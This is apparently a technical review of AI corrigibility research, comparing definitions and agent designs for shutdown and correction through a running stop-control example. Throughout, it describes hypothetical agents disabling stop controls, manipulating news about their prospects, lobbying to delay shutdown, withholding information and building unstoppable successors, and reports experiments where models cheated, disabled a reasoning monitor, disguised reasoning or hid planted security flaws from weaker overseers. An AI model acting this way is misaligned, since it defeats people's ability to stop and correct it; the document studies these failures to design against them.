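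The difference between the two narrows when the agent is unsure of the principal's values. Suppose a shutdown aligned agent is cautious, fully controls whether it shuts down, and doesn't always shut down. Suppose also that whenever the principal might ask for shutdown or fail to be vigilant, the agent thinks shutdown might be better. It can then shut down when it should only by making sure the principal gives the right instruction and following it. But this guarantees obedience only to requests that could occur under the agent's policy, which is weaker than the first condition above.

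### What would happen if the principal changed its mind

Carey and Everitt also connect their conditions to non-obstruction. Turner had suggested that non-obstruction was the underlying reason to want corrigible agents, and Michael Dennis had suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 partly confirms this. It concerns changes to the principal's utility function and behaviour that keep a vigilant principal vigilant. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, after every such change, its policy does at least as well on average as shutdown.

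One direction follows from the proof above. An obedient agent shuts down whenever asked, whatever the reason, so it remains obedient when the principal's goals change. Vigilance is preserved by assumption, so the principal still does at least as well as it would with shutdown.

To prove the other direction, suppose the agent might ignore a shutdown request in some situation. We can imagine a principal that makes the request in exactly that situation and loses so much if the agent ignores it that shutdown would have been better on average. Similarly, if the principal ever fails to request shutdown when it should, we can imagine one that suffers an enormous loss from that failure. A single failure of either kind therefore makes the agent obstructive for some possible principal.

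The manipulative chatbot fails this test because its policy serves the user only as long as its assumption about what she wants is correct. If she comes to want only its obedience, the policy is worth −1 to her, while shutdown is worth 0.

However, Carey and Everitt compare the agent's policy with shutting the agent down after its first move, whereas Turner compares it with never switching the agent on. The agent that makes itself indispensable by lowering the value of Stop to −12 is non-obstructive in Carey and Everitt's sense, because letting the plan run is always better than stopping. By Turner's baseline, it obstructs the principal in cases 2 and 3, since the principal gets −10 instead of 6 or 0. Caution rules this agent out but isn't part of Theorem 14.

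Designers would need the principal's true utility function to check vigilance and caution exactly, and if they had it, they could build an agent to maximise it. The definition is more useful as a standard for judging methods that don't need the true utility function.

### Harms's measure of the principal's power

Max Harms, an AI researcher, proposed measuring how far outcomes follow the principal's values through the principal's own actions. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, make this kind of power central to an agent's purpose, arguing that its overriding objective should be to empower its principals to guide, correct and control it. In Harms's earlier formula, we draw two sets of values, v and w, independently from a fixed distribution:

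power = average of v(outcome if the principal holds w but acts on v) − average of v(outcome if the principal holds w and acts on w)

Both terms measure how good the outcome is according to v. Their difference is how much better the outcome is when the principal acts on v instead of on unrelated values.

Harms illustrates the formula with a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. Her meal is worth 44.5 on average. If she had acted on random values, the meal would have been worth 13.3 on average, so her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants never made mistakes, her power would rise to about 57.

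Now suppose the servants ignore her orders and read her preferences from her face. She gets pizza every day, but her power under Harms's measure is 0 because her orders no longer affect anything. The servants would still fully satisfy non-obstruction as long as they read her correctly.

Under this measure, a principal can also get everything it asks for and still have no power. If pizza is the easiest food to provide, an AI might gain by making everyone order it, whatever they really want. Every order would succeed, but the principal would order pizza whichever values it had, so the two terms would be equal and its power would be 0.

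In the running example, we can treat the three cases as three sets of values with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With all three options available, the first term is 7.8 and the second is 1.98, so the principal's power is the difference, 5.82. It falls to 5.16 without Stop, 4.8 without Redirect and 0 with only Go.

Because the measure is a difference, losses that lower both terms equally do not change it. If the agent made every outcome worse by 5, both terms would fall by 5 and the principal's power would stay at 5.82. A penalty for using Stop also has no effect until it reaches 4, when the principal starts to use Redirect instead in case 3.

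The formula also doesn't penalise an agent for changing what the principal wants, since it draws the values from a fixed distribution. Harms therefore multiplied the increase in power by a second factor for how similar the principal's likely values are to what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. This factor is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. It discourages both brainwashing and teaching, and he regarded it as clearly inadequate.

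The measure also depends on how it weights different moments in the principal's life. Harms considered averaging it over all of them, but then an agent might keep following an early order to make paperclips despite any number of later orders to stop. An agent told to shut down might also keep running because some later version of the principal might want to use it. He preferred to give most weight to the present, but did not settle how an agent should decide what counts as the present.

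Harms later found a much more serious flaw, caused by the formula's minus sign. Suppose the agent can tell both what the principal orders and what it really values, and can cause a disaster worth −100 by anyone's values. It causes the disaster when the orders match the principal's values and obeys when they don't. In the formula's second term, the principal always acts on its real values, so the disaster always happens and the term is −100. In the first term, the values the principal acts on match its real values only 46% of the time, so the average is about −42. The principal's power is the difference, about 58, ten times what it was with an obedient agent. But real principals usually order what they want, so this agent would nearly always cause the disaster.

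Removing the second term would remove the incentive, but an agent given an unclear order might then follow the most common values, which could involve gathering power until someone clarified the order. Harms concluded that people should keep the formula only as a warning, though he still supports corrigibility as an agent's single goal. The formula's flaw doesn't refute the idea that a principal's actions should make a difference, but it is good evidence that a plausible definition can be dangerous to maximise.

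### Which removals each definition detects

None of the four definitions reliably detects all five kinds of removal in the table below.

Non-obstruction comes closest, because it counts every loss that leaves the principal worse off than without the agent. It also covers changes to the principal's wishes, if we keep judging by the original goals. A principal persuaded to choose Go every time gets −10 in cases 2 and 3, where it would otherwise have got 6 and 0. But to apply the definition, we have to predict how the principal would behave under each goal, with and without the agent. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has observed that an agent needs to know something about human values to avoid manipulation in the strongest sense. Non-obstruction helps explain why, since the agent has to know which kinds of persuasion would serve each goal and which would defeat it.

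Policy-modification corrigibility concerns only the agent's own policy, so it can miss a copy that keeps running on another server. Shutdown instructability covers copies, because shutdown in that model includes shutting down every subagent.

| Kind of removal | Non-obstruction | Policy-modification corrigibility | Shutdown instructability | Harms's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted option | Yes, if the principal would have had it without the agent | Yes, if it was a way to change the agent | Only if it was shutdown | Yes |
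| Command without effect | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but it can miss copies | Yes for shutdown, including copies | Yes |
| Costly option | Yes, if the principal ends up worse off than without the agent | No | Only if shutdown becomes worse than neutral on average | Only if the cost changes what the principal does or depends on its values |
| Withheld information | Yes, if the principal would have had it without the agent | No, unless the principal no longer knows how to make changes | Only if the principal proceeds when stopping is better given what it knows | Yes, if the principal's actions serve its values less well |
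| Changed wishes | Yes, judged by the original goals | Only if fewer changes remain possible | Only if the principal fails to request a shutdown it needs | Only through the similarity factor, which also penalises teaching |

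## Agent designs that leave the principal's options open

We can use a definition of corrigibility to judge an agent, but designers still have to give the agent an objective that makes it behave corrigibly. Several proposals change what the agent values, and one choice in the running example shows how they differ.

Suppose Redirect has failed, so an informed principal will run the plan in case 1 and stop it in cases 2 and 3. The agent values a running plan at 1 and a stopped plan at 0. Before the principal learns the case, the agent can disable the stop control, which lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05. An ordinary maximiser has an expected payoff of 0.6 if it leaves the control alone and 0.95 if it disables it, so it disables the control.

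### Utility indifference

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating an agent for being stopped, an approach called *utility indifference*. The agent has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another, U_S, which rewards it for shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues study a version in which the agent takes a first action a and then either observes a button press or doesn't. Its utility is

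U = U_N if it observes no press

U = U_S + θ(a) if it observes a press

θ(a) = E[U_N | a, no press] − E[U_S | a, press]

If we weight the first two lines by their probabilities and add them, the U_S terms cancel, leaving E[U | a] = E[U_N | a, no press]. The agent therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Leaving the control alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.95, so the agent leaves it alone. If the principal then presses the button, the agent can no longer change θ, so it maximises U_S and shuts down.

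The same cancellation means that the agent doesn't care, before a press, how well a shutdown would go. Suppose the control is worn out. If repairing it is worth 0.99 and leaving it broken is worth 1, the agent leaves it broken. If the agent could use the copper in the control's wire to improve the plan by 0.02, it would cut the wire. It would also dismantle any equipment needed only for a safe shutdown if the parts were useful elsewhere. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that such agents make long-term investments even when they are very likely to be shut down before the investments pay off.

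A further problem arises when a press is evidence about the agent's prospects. Suppose the plan is harmful in cases 2 and 3 because it produces far too much of something the agent likes, so the agent values a running plan at 3 in those cases. If it leaves the control alone, case 1 is the only case in which it observes no press, so leaving the control is worth 1. If it disables the control, it never observes a press, and its average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 − 0.05 = 1.75, so it now disables the control. Soares and colleagues call this *managing the news*. An agent can also manage the news by arranging for someone to press the control whenever its prospects look bad.

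### Causal indifference

*Causal indifference* removes the link between the button and the news by evaluating each action as if someone outside the model had set the principal's instruction. One way to write it is

V(a) = (1 − w) × E[U_N | a, do(no press)] + w × E[U_S | a, do(press)]

where w is a weight that the designers fix in advance. Since the agent's action cannot change w, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

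Let w be 0.4, and let U_S be 1 for a proper shutdown and 0 otherwise. In the example where the agent likes the harmful cases, leaving the control alone is worth 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.48. Disabling it is worth 0.6 × 1.75 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.03, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent would also give up 0.01 of its score to repair a worn-out control, because a failed shutdown now lowers its score.

These results depend on where in the chain the designers set the instruction. If they set it at the principal's end of the wire, the agent has a reason to keep the wire intact. If they set it at the agent's end, the signal arrives in the model whatever has happened to the wire, so the agent will again cut the wire for its copper.

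Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to help the principal decide well. The agent's score takes the principal's instruction as given, so if telling the principal which case holds would lower that score by 0.01, the agent will stay silent, even though its silence lowers the principal's expected utility from 6 to 2. The agent won't give up any of its score to mislead the principal, but it also has no reason to avoid misleading the principal as a by-product of something else. The fixed weight can also distort the agent's planning, because an agent with w at 0.4 prepares for shutdown as if it were 40% likely even when everyone knows the plan is good.

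### Penalties for changing what the agent can achieve

Other designers keep the agent's original goal and subtract a penalty for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* compares how easily the agent can reach each state s from its present position and from a baseline position:

penalty = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

where R is higher the sooner and more reliably the agent can reach s. The penalty counts losses only. An agent that disables its stop control can still stop itself, and it has become more likely to reach the states in which the plan runs. It has lost nothing by this measure, so it pays no penalty.

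*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner and his co-authors developed, counts gains as well. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them after an action a and after doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|) / scale

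Here Q_i is the agent's attainable utility for goal i, and λ determines how cautious the agent is. The scale can be the sum of the attainable utilities after the agent does nothing.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to be running at the end. The agent can achieve this with probability 0.6 if it leaves the control alone and with certainty if it disables the control. The scaled penalty for disabling it is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the agent gains 0.35 by doing so. It therefore leaves the control alone if λ is above about 0.53. If a running plan were worth 100 to the agent, λ would have to be about 60, so designers who underestimate the plan's value to the agent will set λ too low.

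The absolute value also penalises changes that the principal would welcome. If the stop control is already broken, repairing it lowers the chance that the agent is running at the end from 1 to 0.6, so the agent incurs a penalty. It likewise incurs a penalty for telling an uninformed principal that the plan may be harmful. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the existing balance of control between agent and principal, even when that balance is bad.

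Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ as the agent works. It also replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any set of *overseers*, such as smaller AI models, which rate each possible action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and the scores of a safe baseline action. At each step t the agent picks the action with the highest U − λ_t × Δ, a controller observes the resulting loss ℓ_t, between 0 and 1, and λ changes by the rule

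λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (ℓ_t − α)

where α is the loss rate the designers will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one.

Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 decisions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a level of caution at which the agent always takes the baseline action. Above λ̄ there are no losses, so λ falls. It can therefore never rise more than one step past λ̄, which limits how many losses can have pushed it up. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a baseline action that never causes a loss, and overseers that score every other action differently from the baseline. It makes no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. The basic version needs the controller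 to observe each loss immediately and exactly, though the bound weakens only gradually with noise or delay.

In Overman and Bayati's main experiment, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, they secretly instructed it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the patches with only four random files from the project for context. The minimal patch served as the baseline.

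| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated penalty, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated penalty, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers could spot the flaws, because the controller falls back to the minimal patch whenever they fail. The number of problems the agent still solved is a better test. Ignoring the overseers and picking the thorough patch at random 9% of the time, and the minimal patch otherwise, would also have let through about 5% flawed patches and solved about 13.5% of the problems. At the 5% target, the overseers therefore added about two solved problems out of 300.

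The method did better in a text-based adventure game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, where it had to limit ethical violations. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without the penalty.

A limit on the average loss offers little protection for a stop control, because the agent needs to disable it only once. In the running example, suppose the overseers' penalty for disabling the control is 0.4, so λ must be at least 0.875 to keep the agent from doing so. If λ starts at 1, with η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, each safe action lowers λ by 0.005. After 26 safe actions, λ is too low and the agent disables the control. The controller then raises λ by 0.095, but the principal has already lost Stop. One loss in 27 decisions is still within the 5% target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes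 and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

### Indifference to how long the agent runs

Thornley's earlier theorems suggest that an agent with complete preferences will usually care whether someone presses its shutdown button, so he proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. He calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory*, and measures its length by the number of steps before shutdown. A *POST-agent*, named after "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

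This might seem to imply that the agent would decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a capable agent never faces a choice between definite lengths. It always thinks that it might be shut down early or late whatever it does, since an agent that gave some length zero probability could never learn that it was wrong. Its choices are therefore between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different probabilities. His argument about these choices has four steps:

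1. With three further conditions that he expects capable agents to meet, POST extends to lotteries, so the agent has no preference between two lotteries unless they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.
2. An agent that has no preference between several results won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who likes all the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.
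3. The agent therefore has the property of *Neutrality*, which means that it never pays to shift probability between trajectory lengths. If one option is at least as good as another given each possible length, and better given some length, the agent chooses it.
4. If resisting shutdown always has some cost of this kind, and the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, it never resists.

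In the running example, suppose the plan has at least a small chance of stopping and at least a small chance of running, whatever the agent does. If the plan stops, the agent gets 0 after leaving the control alone and −0.05 after disabling it. If the plan runs, the agent gets 1 after leaving the control alone and 0.95 after disabling it. The agent leaves the control alone because that is better in both cases, even though disabling it would make the plan much more likely to run.

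Neutrality alone doesn't determine how an agent should trade early gains against later ones. Thornley derives a stronger property, *Neutrality+*, by adding some standard conditions on preferences. An agent with this property scores each option by adding up its expected utility given each length, without weighting the lengths by how likely the option makes them. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Designers can scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if each length had any fixed probability they like. The agent behaves like someone who is sure they can't affect when they will die.

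An agent that compares its options separately for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is, might be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally and almost certainly keep running, or steal $2 and almost certainly be shut down. If it keeps running, it earns another $100. Working legally yields about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because stealing yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley points out that the agent would let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal. This is a good answer for a $2 theft, but not for a first mistake that does irreversible harm.

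The news problem also returns if the agent values a running plan at 3 in cases 2 and 3 but at only 1 in case 1. Being left running with the control intact is evidence of case 1, so leaving the control alone scores about 1, while disabling it scores about 1.75 − 0.05 = 1.7. Thornley discusses similar cases, in which surviving is evidence of the agent's own power. He expects the agent to resist only feebly in them, because surviving a feeble attempt is even better evidence of power. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the evidence concerns the plan, and the agent gains more the more reliably it disables the control. His other suggestion, a large deduction for resisting, does work, but the deduction would have to be about 0.4 rather than 0.05.

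### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths by lowering the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. In simulated grids where the agents collected coins, they learned to choose between lengths almost perfectly randomly and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

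Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this way of measuring usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 if it presses a button that extends the run. An agent that picks the length at random gets a perfect score because it collects the most coins possible for each length. But it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run could be worth any amount. Thorstad doubts that the danger of agents resisting shutdown is well enough established to justify such a loss.

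The loss arises only if the agent has to extend its own run. A principal that wants 100 coins can usually leave the agent on. The loss is greater for work in which the agent must protect its own operation without help, as a space probe might.

### Whether incomplete preferences survive a series of choices

Critics have argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that discovers 3 facts to a long run that discovers 2, but has no preference between a certain short run and either long run. It starts with the better long run. Someone offers to swap it for the short run, then offers to swap that for the worse long run. An agent that accepts each swap half the time has a 25% chance of ending up with 2 facts when it could have kept 3. A capable agent might notice this and complete its preferences, and it would then care again about how long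 it runs.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. If it has given up the better long run, it refuses the worse one. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect present preferences. Thornley answers that designers only need agents that can behave like this, whether or not we call them rational. He also notes that in deployment the agent will only choose between lotteries covering the same lengths, and Neutrality+ makes its preferences between those complete.

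This seems to answer the original objection, but Thornley acknowledges that his agents violate another standard condition, Independence, which leaves them open to a different kind of exploitation. In the news example, the agent pays 0.05 to disable the control before anyone learns the case. Once it knows the case, a running plan is no longer evidence of anything, and the agent would restore the control if paid 0.01. The control would then be back in place, and the agent would have lost 0.04.

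Resolute choice would prevent that loss too, but only because the agent would stick to its plan and keep the control disabled. So the defence that preserves the agent's incomplete preferences can work against the principal here. Thornley's remaining answers are practical. He expects that changing their own preferences would be difficult for agents and take significant resources. He also thinks they would usually do it in a way that used few resources and was obvious enough for people to notice in time to shut them down.

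### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse correction. Each action includes a decision to accept or refuse any update to the agent's goal, where shutdown counts as an update. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to pay for any other way of avoiding updates. The transformation then replaces the agent's reward with

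R_C(s, action) = Q(s, action while refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates

Q is the predicted long-run value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent gets this reward when it selects the action, and it maximises only its current reward, so it has no incentive to favour one later goal over another.

With δ at 0.01, the running example gives these values:

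| Agent's action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the control alone, refuse to stop | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the control alone, agree to stop | 0.6 | 1.01 |
| Disable the control, refuse to stop | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the control, agree to stop | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The agent leaves the control alone and agrees to stop. It does the same if it values a running plan at 3 in cases 2 and 3, because the prediction assumes refusal in every case and so isn't affected by the information a press would give.

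Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the approved channels. His main theorem is that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided the goal doesn't directly value which goal the agent has. Until the first update request, the transformed agent also serves the original goal as well as the original agent would. This performance result assumes that an action's consequences don't depend on which goal the agent has. It could fail if people treated corrigible agents differently, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more with them.

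Two further theorems concern the timing of the reward. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can be indifferent to being interrupted mid-action only if its reward depends on the situation and the action chosen, not on the result. An agent rewarded this way gets its reward before the action has any effect, so it also gains nothing by tampering with its own goal, even if training has taught it to value the reward signal itself.

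Hudson tested the transformation in two simulated grids. In the first, the agent could disable two sources of shutdown signals, one approved and one unapproved. It was supposed to disable the unapproved source and accept shutdown from the approved one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so. Agents with ordinary training almost never did, and neither did agents that Hudson rewarded for accepting updates or programmed always to accept them. In the second grid, the agent picked fruit and triggered an update if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. Agents with the transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents given large rewards for updates did almost as well overall, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them to seek an update.

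He also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitoring model read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The figures are averages over the three models.

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told how to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
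| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before but nearly always left the monitor on, as the theory predicts for an agent that keeps its original goal and stops resisting correction. But Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt instead of training the models on it. He also didn't compare this prompt with a plain instruction to leave the monitor on, so the result may show only that the models follow instructions about monitoring.

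The transformed agent shares some gaps with an agent with utility indifference. Its reward assumes that it refuses to stop, so a working stop control adds nothing to the predicted value of an action. It won't give up 0.01 in value to repair the control, and it will cut the wire if using the copper improves the plan by 0.02. Hudson notes that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect and suggests adding incentives for caution. He also warns that the agent isn't discouraged from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and that designers should therefore make sure it always loses something by interfering with the update channel.

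### Nayebi's five ranked terms

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) separates the agent's safety requirements from its task and gives them much more weight. The setting is a single round of Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, in a version where the agent can send messages. The agent's utility is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with each weight larger than the next.

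| Term | What it rewards | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting for the human scores 1, anything else −1 | −1 to 1 |
| U₂, access to the switch | Loses as much as the expected chance that the switch works has changed | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every statement the agent makes is true, otherwise −1 | −1 to 1 |
| U₄, low impact | A version of the AUP penalty for an agent that is unsure of the state | −1 to 0 |
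| U₅, the task | The ordinary goal | −B to B |

Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch as it was, makes only true statements, keeps its impact to a minimum and then does the task as well as these limits allow. The weights have to satisfy three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅

where c is the size of the U₄ penalty that the agent must not accept for the sake of the task. The first condition ensures that bypassing the human never pays. Bypassing costs the agent 2α₁, and the most it could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task together is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The second condition does the same for lying, and the third for high-impact actions.

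In the running example, B is 10 and c is 0.4, and the weights 120, 100, 70, 60 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. If the agent disables the stop control and acts, it loses 240 on the first term, and the task can make up at most 20 of that. The agent therefore waits however confident it is that the plan is good, unlike the agent in the original off-switch game, which defers only while it is uncertain. But if some result of the task carried a reward in the thousands, the same weights would no longer protect the control. The theorem depends on the limit B, so designers have to enforce that limit.

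An agent that sends no messages satisfies the truthfulness term, because it has made no false statements. If the agent's task goal is the same as the principal's, the fifth term gives it a reason to share what it knows. But an agent that only wants the plan to run can hide which case holds, so that the principal lets the plan run, and still score 1 for truthfulness. Nayebi also proves that the principal's expected utility is at least 0, but only by assuming Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution, which can hold even when the agent withholds information from the principal.

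The second term penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement. The single-round game has no repair action, but if it had one, raising the switch's reliability from 60% to 100% would incur a penalty of 0.4 × 100 = 40, more than the agent could gain from the task. Nayebi's theorem is consistent with this result because his five conditions for corrigibility omit the earlier requirement that an agent should tend to repair safety measures. Designers who want repairs would have to penalise only reductions in the switch's reliability.

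Nayebi also shows that, for an agent that has learned its utilities imperfectly, the probability of a failure (not waiting, lying or having too much impact) is at most a constant times a combined error. The combined error is the agent's errors in planning plus four times the error in its learned utility. With the weights above, the constant is about 0.32, so a combined error of 0.1 limits the probability to about 3.2%. But the error in the learned utility is measured as the largest error across all possible histories of the game, including histories that never came up in training. Good average performance in tests doesn't establish that this error is small. An agent could have learned every term well and still badly misjudge one unfamiliar situation in which disabling the control looks harmless.

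## Successor systems and the loss of oversight by delegation

In the running example, the agent could hand the plan to a new system and then obey the order to stop, while the new system carried the plan out. The new system is a *successor*, a system that an agent creates or turns itself into, and that acts after it. Unlike tampering with a control, handing work to a successor leaves the stop control working and the agent responsive to it, so an inspector who presses Stop and watches the agent shut down will find nothing wrong.

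A model that contains only an agent and a principal can't represent the loss of oversight by delegation. Carey and Everitt's shutdown event partly addresses this because it covers all subagents. But the agent decides what to build long before anyone presses Stop, so the model's state must also record which systems are running. The subagents in Cartesian frames don't represent successors, because each subagent is part of a larger agent's choice, whereas a successor can go on choosing after its maker has stopped.

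### Holtman's second assembly line

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent in charge of a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car always earns it 1. A petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. People will press the button after the sixth step unless the agent diverts some of its capacity to lobbying them to wait.

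The agent can also interrupt production for one step to build a second line, which makes ten petrol cars per step under the control of a sub-agent. One type of sub-agent stops when the main agent sends it a signal. The other can't process signals and never stops. Both cost the same to build. Holtman compared four versions of the main agent:

| Main agent | Second line it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
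| No correction | Stoppable | Lobbies at almost every step before the press |
| Full compensation for the press | Either, since it is indifferent | None |
| Full compensation, plus a penalty for losing the means to do well after a press | Stoppable | None |
| 90% compensation | Stoppable | Delays the press by two steps |

The uncorrected agent builds the stoppable line for its own benefit, because it predicts the button press, after which an unstoppable line would lose it 20 per step. It sends the stop signal one step early because the signal takes a step to arrive.

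Full compensation is a form of utility indifference, so the agent has no reason to lobby. It also has no reason to care what the second line does after the press, because the compensation grows to cover any loss.

Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 at any step from which an agent with the post-press goal could earn less than 5 in total. With an unstoppable line running, the factory would lose 20 per step on petrol cars and earn at most 10 on electric ones, so the penalty applies and the agent builds the stoppable line. However, the penalty depends on how much the factory can earn, and only indirectly on whether anyone can stop the line. An unstoppable line that made four petrol cars per step would lose only 8 per step, so the factory could still gain 2. If the factory ran indefinitely, these gains would total 20 at the simulation's discount factor of 0.9. That is well above the threshold,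 so the agent would be indifferent again.

The agent with 90% compensation values the future after a press at 90% of what it would have earned without the press, plus 10% of what it will actually earn. An unstoppable line therefore reduces that value by 2 for each step after the press, which is enough to make the agent choose a stoppable line that is equally expensive. But the 10% weight on actual earnings also gives the agent a weak reason to lobby for delay. When both lines make petrol cars, the factory earns 40 per step before the press and 10 after it, so each step of delay is worth about 3 to the agent, while each step of lobbying loses it one petrol car, worth 2.

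Raising the compensation to 99% would make each step of delay worth only about 0.3, so lobbying would no longer be worthwhile, and the unstoppable line would still be slightly worse. This works only because the two lines cost the same. If the stop function made the line cost more, the remaining 1% might not be enough to make the agent include it.

Even the stoppable line takes its stop signal from the main agent, not from the factory's owners. If the owners cut the main agent's power before it passed on the signal, the second line would keep running. The principal has a stop control over the sub-agent only if the order can reach it without the main agent's help.

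Holtman also describes a production line that makes only petrol engines. The goal that applies after the button press counts finished cars, so the agent loses nothing by making engines, and none of the four versions has a reason to give this line a stop function. Designers could penalise the agent for creating anything unstoppable, but they would then have to define what counts as its creation. For example, the agent might subsidise a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for its cars. It can stop the subsidy when people press the button, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent members from continuing with their own money.

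Holtman's proofs rely on a different remedy. An agent that is unsure what it will need later will usually want sub-agents it can stop and redirect, even if it has to give something up to get them. That is plausible, but it gives the agent a reason to keep control of its sub-agents itself. An agent that wants the plan to run no matter what has no matching reason to give the principal control of them.

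### A definition that covers every descendant

Nayebi extends the off-switch game to many rounds and adds an action that creates a new agent. The state at each round consists of the environment and a list describing every active sub-agent. If either the agent or the human chooses to switch off, the game enters a shutdown state that it never leaves. An agent is corrigible in this game if it meets four conditions at every round before shutdown:

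1. It shuts down on request.
2. It never disables, hides or presses the off switch, and never raises the expected loss of human control above what it would be if the agent did nothing.
3. Every agent it creates meets conditions 1 to 3 at all future rounds.
4. Within these limits, it pursues its task as well as it can.

The third condition refers to itself because a simpler version wouldn't be enough. Suppose it required only that every new agent obey shutdown orders. The agent in the running example could then build a successor that obeys, and the successor could build a third system that doesn't. The first agent would still meet the simpler condition, because the only system it built obeys. When the principal learns that case 2 holds and presses Stop, the agent and its successor shut down, but the third system runs the plan and the principal gets −10. If the condition also required obedience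 from anything the successor builds, the third system would have to obey, but it could build a fourth that doesn't.

The definition isn't circular as long as the game has a last round. A system created in the last round has no later rounds in which to misbehave. Whether an agent meets the third condition one round earlier depends only on what its creations could do in the last round. We can repeat this reasoning for each earlier round, back to the first.

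The condition also doesn't give any agent an incentive to satisfy it. In Nayebi's main theorem for many rounds, new agents inherit their maker's ranked utility terms because the action that creates them copies those terms. In the model, switching off ends the game for every system on the list. Engineers would have to build both mechanisms and make sure the list was complete.

The theorem also gives weak guarantees for agents that plan far ahead. In a single round, the bound on the probability of a failure grows with the agent's errors. Over many rounds, the bound also multiplies those errors by the sum of 1/γ^t over the rounds t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.3, this sum is about 73,000 for ten rounds. If γ is 0.5 or more, no choice of weights meets the theorem's conditions, and Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards instead. An agent that builds successors is likely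 to plan far enough ahead that its γ is above 0.5.

### Losing control gradually

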